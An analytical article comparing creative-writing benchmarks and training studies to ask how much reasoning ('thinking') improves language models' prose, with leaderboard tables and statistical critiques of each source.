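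If all the questions count equally, the ten on elements make up 62.5% of the score. A model that gained one point on each of them, and nothing on plot or character, would raise its mean by 0.63, more than the 0.57 points that separated first place from tenth on this leaderboard. Reasoning models might do well on these questions, since they can go through the list and check that each element, such as the tablecloth, is in the story.

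Mazur acknowledges the worry that models can't judge literary quality. He responds that the grades for plot and character have a correlation of 0.949 with the grades for the elements, which are easier to judge, and he takes this as a sign that the graders are measuring something real. But the same correlation would appear if a grader formed one overall impression of a story and based every grade on it, and the grades for plot and character would then add almost no information.

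### From R1 to GPT-5.4

By March 2025, DeepSeek-R1 led Mazur's ranking of 34 models. These are some of the results.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Rank | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1 | 8.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | Yes | 2 | 8.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 3 | 8.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | No | 4 | 8.39 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 5 | 8.34 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 8 | 8.07 |
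| GPT-4o, November 2024 | No | 13 | 7.87 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 15 | 7.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 18 | 7.62 |
| o1 | Yes | 19 | 7.57 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | No | 24 | 7.36 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 25 | 7.30 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 29 | 6.90 |

Three of the top five models were reasoning models, but others were scattered through the lower half. OpenAI's o3-mini came 29th, below several non-reasoning models that were much worse at mathematics. Mazur suspects that o1 and o3-mini lost marks by forcing too many of their stories to fit the word limit exactly. Checking an answer against its constraints is useful in a coding test, but it may have made those stories worse.

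Whether o1-preview ranks above GPT-4o depends on the version of GPT-4o, as it does on Arena. Mazur's graders put o1-preview above the August 2024 version and below the November one, so an evaluator could have reported either a win or a loss for the reasoning model, depending on which version they chose.

Mazur's later results use a different scale. The last leaderboard with scores out of 10 dates from August 2025 and covers 50 models and seven graders, according to *Lech Mazur Writing* by Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks. The benchmark then switched to comparing pairs of stories, and its ratings now change whenever a model joins or leaves the pool, even without new stories. For that reason, Epoch AI stopped updating its copy after the August leaderboard, and it also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

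In Mazur's spring 2026 ranking of 23 models, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort is first, with an expected win rate of 91.7% against the other models. At medium effort it is second, with 88.8%. The intervals for the two ratings overlap slightly, so the extra effort may have added little. Claude Opus 4.7 is third, but it refused 53 of the 400 story prompts, and its rating covers only the stories it wrote. The highest-ranked model that seems to be non-reasoning is Mistral Medium, in seventh place with 69.9%. An early version of Grok 4.20, a reasoning model, is last with 1.8%.

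EVY's *best llms for writing* lists the top three models on EQ-Bench in April 2026 as Claude Opus 4.7 (2,216 points), GPT-5.5 (2,024) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,991). EVY sells a writing app and wrongly describes the judges as people, so its figures need some caution. If those figures are right, the usual rating formula implies that the judge would prefer Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 about 75% of the time, a much wider lead than any among the top models on Arena. All three models can reason before they answer, but EVY doesn't give their thinking settings.

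### Pairs with and without thinking

In Mazur's table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.12 points higher with thinking than without it. The gap is the same when Mazur leaves out the grades from Llama 3.1 405B, which agreed least with the other graders. The gap between the November and August versions of GPT-4o is larger, at 0.51 points.

R1's lead over V3 is much larger, at 0.92 points, but R1's preference training could account for part of it. Model judges and people have also disagreed about these two models before, with the seven student readers leaning towards V3. The stories those students read didn't have to include ten assigned objects and motives, a requirement that R1's planning may have helped it meet.

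On EQ-Bench, LLM Stats lists Grok 4.1 with thinking at 1,721.9 points and without it at 1,708.6. The usual formula turns the 13.3-point gap into

1 / (1 + 10^(−13.3/400)) = 51.9%

although EQ-Bench's use of winning margins makes this only approximate. Confirming a preference that small would take about 2,600 independent comparisons, and each version writes only 96 pieces. Arena's voters put the two in the opposite order, with the thinking version five places lower. Taken together, the two results suggest that thinking makes almost no difference to Grok 4.1's creative writing.

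In the same table, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Instruct from July 2025, the non-reasoning half of another pair, scored 87.5, the highest of the eleven Qwen scores. A second 235B model is in fifth place. It is presumably the Thinking version, which would mean that Thinking did worse than Instruct, as it does on Arena. The two models were trained separately, so even a clear gap wouldn't isolate the effect of thinking.

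All 13 scores come from the developers themselves, and LLM Stats has verified none of them. xAI seems to have reported EQ-Bench's rating for Grok while Alibaba reported the rubric score, which is out of 100, so the table doesn't show that Grok beats Qwen. (LLM Stats even gives an average for the 13 models, 264.597, which is a mixture of the two scales and means nothing.)

### Hemingway-bench

Surge AI has built a benchmark scored by professional writers, and argues that automated scoring rewards the wrong things. The company sells human evaluation, so it benefits if AI developers distrust automated judges. Its criticism may still be right, but it needs more evidence than a neutral party's would.

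The judges for Hemingway-bench include screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copyeditors who had already completed hundreds of tasks on Surge AI's platform. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, scoring both answers overall and on eight qualities, including humour, coherence and "implicit intent" (what the user wanted but didn't spell out). Some prompts are ordinary requests, such as a bedtime story or an email to a landlord. Others are deliberately hard, such as a piece in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. This mixture reflects what people mean by help with writing better than a set of 32 short-story prompts does.

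Gemini 3 Flash came first in Surge AI's ranking, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three can reason, though Surge AI doesn't say how much reasoning each used. The models date from around the end of 2025, so the ranking doesn't cover Arena's current leaders. Surge AI also tested two versions of GPT-5.2. The judges found the chat version dependable for everyday messages and friendly advice, while the API version was excellent at professional emails but struggled with more creative work.

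Voters on Arena and Surge AI's writers both rank Gemini above GPT-5.2, whereas Mazur's model judges do the reverse.

| Ranking | Judges | Gemini's place | GPT-5.2's place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena creative writing, November 2026 | Members of the public | 14th of 425 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 145th (High) |
| Hemingway-bench | Professional writers | 2nd (Gemini 3 Pro) | Below the top three |
| Mazur, spring 2026 | Language models | 15th of 23 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5th (medium effort) |

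The comparison isn't exact, because the Gemini versions and effort settings differ and Mazur's ten elements make his task unusual. But Arena's voters agree with Surge AI's experts about these two models. That would be odd if their votes were fully explained by Surge AI's criticism that they spend a few seconds on each choice and are swayed by polished formatting.

### The 43% claim

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time, which is below the 50% expected from choosing at random between two stories with no ties. Surge AI adds that many AI companies have noticed a negative correlation between EQ-Bench scores and good writing, but doesn't name them.

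It gives no sample size for the 43%. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from 34% to 53%, which includes the 50% expected by chance, and with 1,000 it would run from 40% to 46%. The words "as little as" also suggest that 43% was the lowest of several results. If the experts could call a tie and Surge AI counted every tie as a disagreement, chance agreement would be below 50%.

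In one example, a user asked for a story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model then in second place on EQ-Bench wrote a story that had four metaphors in its first five sentences and followed its narrator past college to a law degree and an ex-wife. Several experts compared it with Gemini 3 Flash's story, and all of them preferred Gemini's. The EQ-Bench judge favored the second-place model's story on seven of the nine criteria, including how well it followed the prompt.

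EQ-Bench did mark that story down on two criteria, verbosity and poetic overload, but these were outweighed by seven others on which the same ornate style seems to have earned credit. Surge AI shows the strength of each preference in plus signs, which total 28 for the overwritten story and 3 for Gemini's.

Another example is less fair to EQ-Bench, because the rubric was designed for stories and includes a criterion for "world and atmosphere". An angry mother wanted a text message to send to her partner, and the judge praised the worse answer for its organisation and transitions, which are out of place in a text. This failure is a good reason not to use the rubric for personal messages, but it doesn't show that EQ-Bench ranks story writers badly.

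There is also evidence in EQ-Bench's favour. Its designers knew about several of these problems, since CodeSOTA lists controls for length, the order of the two answers, verbosity and poetic incoherence, and overly complex vocabulary can also lower a model's score. An earlier project, described in EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, tested the judges themselves. Each judge graded writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria, and the results included a measure of how much it favoured its own writing or that of related models. Such favouritism is a reasonable concern when a Claude judge ranks a Claude model first. But Surge AI complains that EQ-Bench ranks weaker models above Claude Sonnet, which would be strange if favouritism were the main fault.

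The best independent figure for how often model judges agree with human preferences comes from *LitBench*, a dataset of story pairs from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched human preferences on 73% of the 2,480 test pairs, the highest rate of any judge without special training. Models trained on 43,827 further pairs reached 78%.

The figures of 73% and 43% may both be accurate. If a judge is right about 90% of the time when one story is clearly better, and guesses when the two are close, it will score 73% on a test where 58% of the pairs are clear. Near the top of a leaderboard, nearly all pairs are close, and the same judge would score about 50%. It would score lower only if it favored something that experts dislike, such as metaphors. Surge AI doesn't report how often experts disagreed with one another, so we don't know how much agreement a perfect judge could have achieved.

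For these reasons, EQ-Bench is probably useful for telling strong writing models from weak ones, but a poor guide to which of two leading models a reader would prefer. Most matched pairs consist of two leading models.

### Writing scores and general ability

A different objection applies to all these rankings, and to human voters as well. Schapiro and colleagues compared several benchmarks with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The first three benchmarks in the table measure creative writing, and the last two measure how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same open-ended prompt repeatedly. The final column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the differences between models' scores that a straight-line prediction from MMLU-Pro would account for.

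| Benchmark | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Share accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena creative writing | 0.87 | 76% |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 0.77 | 59% |
| Mazur's short stories | 0.47 | 22% |
| NoveltyBench | −0.32 | 10% |
| Hivemind | −0.59 | 35% |

The Arena figure is based on 40 models, which gives it a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.93. Its lead over EQ-Bench could therefore be partly due to chance.

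Scores on a test with questions on law and chemistry predict much of Arena's creative-writing ranking, with a correlation of 0.87. This doesn't necessarily mean that voters were rewarding knowledge. A model that loses track of details, such as who is in the room, will write worse scenes and also fail more exam questions. Developers also tend to improve many abilities at once, so a newer model usually writes better and answers more chemistry questions correctly, even if neither ability helps the other.

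The correlation is probably weaker among the leading models, whose MMLU-Pro scores lie close together. Large exceptions also appear when lower-scoring models are included. GPT-5 at high effort presumably scores far higher on MMLU-Pro than the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, but Arena's voters rank it 71 places lower for creative writing.

To separate writing ability from general ability, Schapiro and colleagues suggest predicting each model's writing score from its general ability, subtracting the prediction and using the remainder. If a model has a rating of 1,500 and others of the same general ability average 1,480 (both figures are invented), only the 20-point difference is specific to its writing. A reasoning model that tops a writing leaderboard may have a very small remainder, because it would be near the top of almost any leaderboard.

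Mazur's lower correlation doesn't make his benchmark a better test of prose, because noise or a quirk in the graders' taste would also lower it. Randomly assigned scores, for example, would have a correlation of about zero.

Ability and writing can also come apart within a single model. NC-Bench's *Prose Variety* lists GPT-5.4 at three settings.

| GPT-5.4 setting | Overall | Creative writing | Prose variety |
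| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning label | 84.32% | 90.94% | 81.26% |
| Low reasoning | 91.41% | 90.51% | 80.88% |
| Reasoning | 93.24% | 91.17% | 79.74% |

Reasoning raised the overall score by nearly nine points and the creative-writing score by 0.23. The creative-writing score was already above 90% and had little room to rise, so its small gain is limited evidence that general ability doesn't directly improve writing. The small fall in prose variety is hard to interpret, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores higher on that measure than Claude Opus 4.

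The negative correlations for NoveltyBench and Hivemind suggest that more capable models tend to repeat themselves more across answers, a weakness that scoring stories one at a time can't detect. When Schapiro and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 40 times for ten nouns as different from one another as possible, it included "quasar" 39 times. Mazur warns that his original benchmark has the same gap, because his graders saw each story alone and couldn't notice a reused plot as a regular user would.

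## Why thinking has added less to writing than to mathematics

Learning to reason has made language models much better at mathematics, but turning thinking on has barely changed most of the writing scores and votes in matched pairs. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects by testing three pairs of open models on two mathematics tests and two writing benchmarks, WritingBench and HelloBench. HelloBench tests long answers to requests from real users. Each cell gives the score without thinking, then with it.

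| Pair | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH 500 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 → R1 (May 2025) | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Only the Qwen3-8B row compares the same model in both modes, with a different system prompt for each. Alibaba trained the two Qwen3-30B models separately, and V3.1 and R1 are different DeepSeek releases. Still, the rows agree closely, and Arena's voters also see almost no difference between the two DeepSeek models.

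Thinking raised scores much more in mathematics than in writing. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gained 59% of the points it had been missing on the AIME and 73% of those on MATH 500, but only 2% of those on WritingBench. This comparison is fairer than the one Liu and colleagues report, which gives the gains as percentages of the starting score. Their figures of 200% for the AIME and 1.2% for writing exaggerate the contrast because the AIME scores started so low.

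A program can mark the mathematics, but models judged the writing. WritingBench used a critic model trained for it, and HelloBench used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such judges tend to give all competent texts similar marks, which could hide an improvement. That can't fully explain the result here, because Liu and colleagues later trained the same Qwen3-8B to score 12 points higher on WritingBench. The judges probably weren't biased against thinking either, since a model judge in the study with seven student readers favoured the reasoning model far more often than the readers did.

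### Planning without checking

Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the steps in the models' chains of thought into five types: setting subgoals, checking an answer, backtracking after an error, working backwards from the desired result, and summarising progress. On MATH 500, checking and backtracking helped models considerably in reaching the right answer. On WritingBench, the models mostly set subgoals and hardly ever checked or backtracked.

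A model asked for a eulogy might plan to open with an anecdote, then write the eulogy without checking whether the anecdote would embarrass the widow. In mathematics, a model can correct a wrong answer by rereading its working. Liu and colleagues think checking could also improve writing, at least where a draft has identifiable faults, such as repetition, a false statement or a missed instruction. They don't expect it to settle matters of taste.

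The lack of checking could also be a result of the task, not the reason thinking helps less with writing. A model learns to check sums because they are often wrong, but a eulogy may contain no such definite errors. If so, making the model check more would lengthen its chain of thought without improving the eulogy. The labels may also be less reliable for writing, because Claude had only a rubric for judging whether a step had helped, whereas for mathematics it could look at the correct answer.

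The explanation would be hard to defend if planning alone could produce large gains once a model had practised it on writing, or if models that learned to check their drafts wrote no better than models with the same training but no checking.

*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) offers some evidence that planning can be enough for thinking to improve writing. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to write very long texts, once prompting it to think first and once prompting it to write directly. The thinking version at first scored close to zero on the reward model for writing, because it still had to learn the required format. It then overtook the direct version and levelled off at a higher score, while its chains of thought kept getting longer. It also scored well above the direct version on Arena-Write, a separate benchmark. The researchers attribute the improvement to planning,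 which they say helped the model organise its ideas and divide the material across a long text.

This result suggests that planning added little in the three pairs partly because nobody had trained those models to plan a piece of writing well. It doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, though. The researchers describe the planning as "reflective", so the model may also have done some checking, and planning probably matters more in a text of many thousands of words than in a birthday message.

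### What the training rewarded

That points to a simpler explanation: verifiable-reward training pays only for correct answers, so nothing in it pushes the thinking to improve a paragraph.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) found that models trained to think mainly on mathematics did poorly at chat and creative writing. Models with similar starting points that had learned to think using a reward model, which rated their answers to ordinary requests, scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across four benchmarks. OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the mathematics models, improved when given the same reward-model training but still scored lower, perhaps because habits from mathematics are hard to undo.

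Both groups of models think before they answer, so this comparison shows that the reward matters but can't show whether thinking does. Part of the lead may come from the reward model and the model judges in benchmarks of this kind giving high scores to similar writing. The comparison in *LongWriter-Zero* is more useful here because it uses the same writing reward with and without thinking, and the version that thinks does better.

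It would be too strong to say that rewards never touched prose in any reasoning model, since R1's training ended with some preference rewards.

### Style and disagreement

Reasoning training may also change a model's writing style, so readers could be reacting to the style and not to any benefit from thinking. For example, GPT-5's short sentences may have won it some votes from the seven student readers. A change of style could also make a reasoning model lose votes, which would hide a real gain from thinking.

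This matters for pairs such as R1 and V3, but it can't explain why the gain is so small for Qwen3-8B, whose two modes use the same weights. The same is true of the Claude pairs on Arena. Thinking could still change an answer's style, by making it longer or more tightly organised, but that change would be an effect of thinking.

Gurung and Lapata's experiment with novels avoids the problem in another way, because the same unchanged model wrote the chapters with and without plans. Readers preferred the chapters with trained plans, although the vocabulary was about equally varied. Unique words made up 33.2% of a chapter with a trained plan and 32.7% of one without a plan. This measure is crude and would miss a change in tone or an increase in clichés, but it makes it less likely that readers were simply responding to richer vocabulary.

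Disagreement between readers is another possible reason why gains look small. Gurung and Lapata had three people judge each of 20 pairs of chapters, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.21 for overall preference and 0.06 for language. To see what that does to a preference rate, suppose that one chapter in each pair really is better, that every reader has the same chance of spotting it, and that ties aren't allowed. Then

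observed preference rate = 50% + (true rate − 50%) × √kappa

If thinking produced the better chapter 60% of the time, readers whose agreement has a kappa of 0.21 would choose the thinking version only 54.6% of the time. It takes about 100 independent votes to distinguish 60% from an even split, and about 460 to distinguish 54.6%. When judging language, where kappa is 0.06, readers would choose the thinking version only 52.4% of the time.

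Small reader studies can therefore easily miss a real gain. But disagreement doesn't explain the scores in Liu and colleagues' pilot study, because no panel of readers produced them. It doesn't clearly explain the near-even results on Arena either, because the formula assumes that disagreement is error. If readers disagree because they want different things from a story, a preference rate of 52% is the group's actual rate, not an underestimate of 60%.

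Of these explanations, the one about rewards has the best support. Unlike the others, it also implies that thinking should help more once a developer trains it for writing.

### Teaching a model to revise

Liu and colleagues tested their own explanation by training Qwen3-8B to check and revise its drafts. To make each training example, a writer model drafted an answer, and a judge model scored it against a rubric and listed its faults. The writer then restated the faults as if it had found them itself, in phrases like "Wait, I found that...", and rewrote the answer. The researchers kept a revision only if its score went up, and they allowed at most three rounds. In the finished example, the first draft and the criticisms became the chain of thought, and the last successful revision became the answer.

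Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 3,000 such examples and then went through reinforcement learning on 5,000 requests. At that stage, DeepSeek-V3.1 compared each answer with a strong reference answer, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. It also marked every passage of self-criticism. A passage earned +1 if it found a real fault, proposed a good fix and led to that fix in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. A losing answer got a reward of zero. For any other answer,

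reward = 0.25 × answer mark + 0.75 × average mark for self-criticism

An answer that beats the reference after four passages of self-criticism, three good and one bad, earns a reward of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.625. An answer that wins with only bad self-criticism earns −0.5, which is worse than losing. This scoring discourages self-criticism for show, and it made chains of thought about 20% shorter than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

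The WritingBench scores below separate the parts of the training.

| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
| --- | --- |
| None | 71.84 |
| Imitating the revised answers only, with no chain of thought | 76.70 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.42 |
| Imitating a larger Qwen model's ordinary thinking | 78.82 |
| The same imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.22 |
| Imitating the revision examples | 80.71 |
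| The revision examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
| The revision examples, then the reward for self-criticism | 83.80 |

The full method adds 11.96 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer and uses no examples of revision, adds 6.58 points, or 55% of that gain. The other 5.38 points aren't all due to checking, because the full method also includes a round of imitation.

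A better baseline is the model that learned to imitate ordinary thinking and then had ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 80.22. Replacing the examples of ordinary thinking with examples of revision adds 2.00 points, and rewarding good self-criticism adds another 1.58. By this measure, learning to check and revise accounts for about 30% of the improvement, and general training on writing tasks accounts for the rest.

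Even that 30% may come partly from better answers in the training data, since the judge's criticism improved the answers in the revision examples. Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by training a model on the revised answers alone. It scored 4.01 points lower than the model trained on the chains of thought as well, so good answers weren't enough. But this control removed both the planning and the checking, and imitating ordinary thinking, which was mostly planning, already closes about half of the gap.

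Changing the design of the reward raised scores by more than the 2.00 points gained from the revision examples. Comparing each answer with a reference, instead of grading it alone, raised the score from 73.42 to 78.42 with one training algorithm and from 75.20 to 77.87 with another.

Checking therefore seems to help, as Liu and colleagues expected, but the reward accounts for more of the improvement. It isn't clear how much of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning depends on thinking, because they ran their models with thinking on. The same training might have improved a model that answers directly just as much.

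The useful revisions also resembled proof-checking less than the explanation implies. On WritingBench, 70% of them improved the general quality of the text, such as its clarity, coherence or depth, while 20% corrected facts or logic and 10% fixed missed instructions. On research reports, where the model had source material to check against, the share correcting facts or logic rose to 35% and the share fixing missed instructions to 24%. A personal letter is probably closer to the WritingBench tasks, since the model has only the user's few lines to check it against.

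Readers probably wouldn't see an improvement of 12 points. After training, this 8-billion-parameter model outscored Claude Sonnet 4 (81.76) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.15) on WritingBench. But Arena's voters rank even the much larger Qwen3-235B below Claude Sonnet 4 for creative writing, so they probably wouldn't prefer the small model. It more likely learned to write text that model judges score highly.

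Liu and colleagues asked three human experts to review the judges' scores for 100 texts, and the experts agreed with 90% of the scores. But they also saw the reasons for the scores, and it is easier to accept a plausible verdict than to reach the same one independently. A blind vote between texts from the trained and untrained models would be much stronger evidence.

### Rewarding plans for novels

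Human readers did judge the results of Gurung and Lapata's training. The training rewarded each plan for how much it lowered the writing model's perplexity on the real next chapter. A reduction of at least 0.05% earned 0.5, at least 1% earned 0.9, and at least 2% earned 1. The lower thresholds matter because most plans barely helped at first, and a model can't learn if it never earns a reward.

Each comparison used 20 pairs of chapters, and people spent about half an hour on each pair. They could call a tie. The published rates imply the following votes.

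| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Rate without ties | Wins as a share of all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained plan against no plan | 12 | 6 | 2 | 66.7% | 60% |
| Trained plan against no plan | 13 | 4 | 3 | 76.5% | 65% |
| Trained plan against untrained plan | 11 | 6 | 3 | 64.7% | 55% |

The comparison between trained and untrained plans, which directly tests the training, has a 95% interval of 41% to 83%. The study provides fair evidence that planning helped this small model, but only weak evidence that training the planner helped further.

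The reward matched readers' choices only loosely. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between the improvement in likelihood and the reader's preference was 0.33. That is better than chance, but a plan can still receive the full reward and lead to a chapter that readers like less.

Training changed the plans much more than the chapters. The share of three-word sequences in the model's reasoning that did not appear in the story notes it was given fell from 61% before training to 30% after. The model seems to have learned to plan by gathering relevant details about the characters and plot before writing, and the reward did not require it to check a draft. If the readers' preference is real, it is evidence that thinking can improve a story without including checking.

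Gurung and Lapata also trained the writing model directly on the same novels, with no reasoning. The trained model's chapters were often repetitive and lost to the untrained model's by 17 votes to 3. So training on good prose isn't enough, at least with only about 1,000 chapters.

The benefit of planning may depend on the genre. Readers preferred the trained plan to no plan for all five chapters from a science-fiction novel. For five chapters from a romance, they preferred the trained plan for two and no plan for two, and one was a tie. Ten chapters are too few to establish a difference, but it's plausible that planning helps more with an invented world than with a love scene, just as thinking helps more on difficult prompts in everyday chat.

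In *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) report that three models improved at storytelling by 9.8% to 13.4% after being rewarded for linking distant ideas. A model judge scored the stories. The researchers planned to run the models with and without reasoning but give only one storytelling figure for each model. Their two tables also disagree slightly about the same models' gains in coding. The results fit the explanation about rewards but add little evidence about the effect of thinking.

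### More thinking on a creative task

If thinking helps a model find ideas, more of it should help on tasks that call for many ideas. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built the CREATE benchmark to test this. One of its 931 questions is how many ways a model can connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. A model scores well by finding many connections that are true, specific and different from one another. The benchmark doesn't involve writing prose, so it tests only one part of creative writing.

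| Model and effort | Score | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini, low | 7.03 | 1,910 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium | 8.54 | 6,351 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 10.16 | 23,370 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 9.12 | 4,287 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 9.04 | 4,480 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 9.05 | 4,484 |
| GPT-4.1 (non-reasoning) | 9.39 | 1,076 |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that more reasoning helps some models and not others. GPT-5-mini scored 45% higher with more effort but used 12 times as many tokens. It found about three times as many true connections, but they were no more varied on average. The flat result for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, is little evidence about the effect of thinking, because its token counts show that it thought about the same amount at every setting.

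GPT-4.1, which did not reason first, beat GPT-5-mini at medium effort. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 the same question several times and pooled the answers, its score rose to 16.04 using about 3,300 tokens, well above GPT-5-mini's best. Some of that rise is automatic because the scoring favours longer lists. Even so, someone who wants ideas for a wedding speech may do better asking a fast model several times than waiting for one long chain of thought.

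Checking had drawbacks on this task too. Claude Haiku 4.5 spent much of its thinking verifying facts and offered fewer connections as a result, and Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld answers that might be wrong. Such caution is useful when a date in a letter has to be right, but it could easily make a first draft of a story duller.
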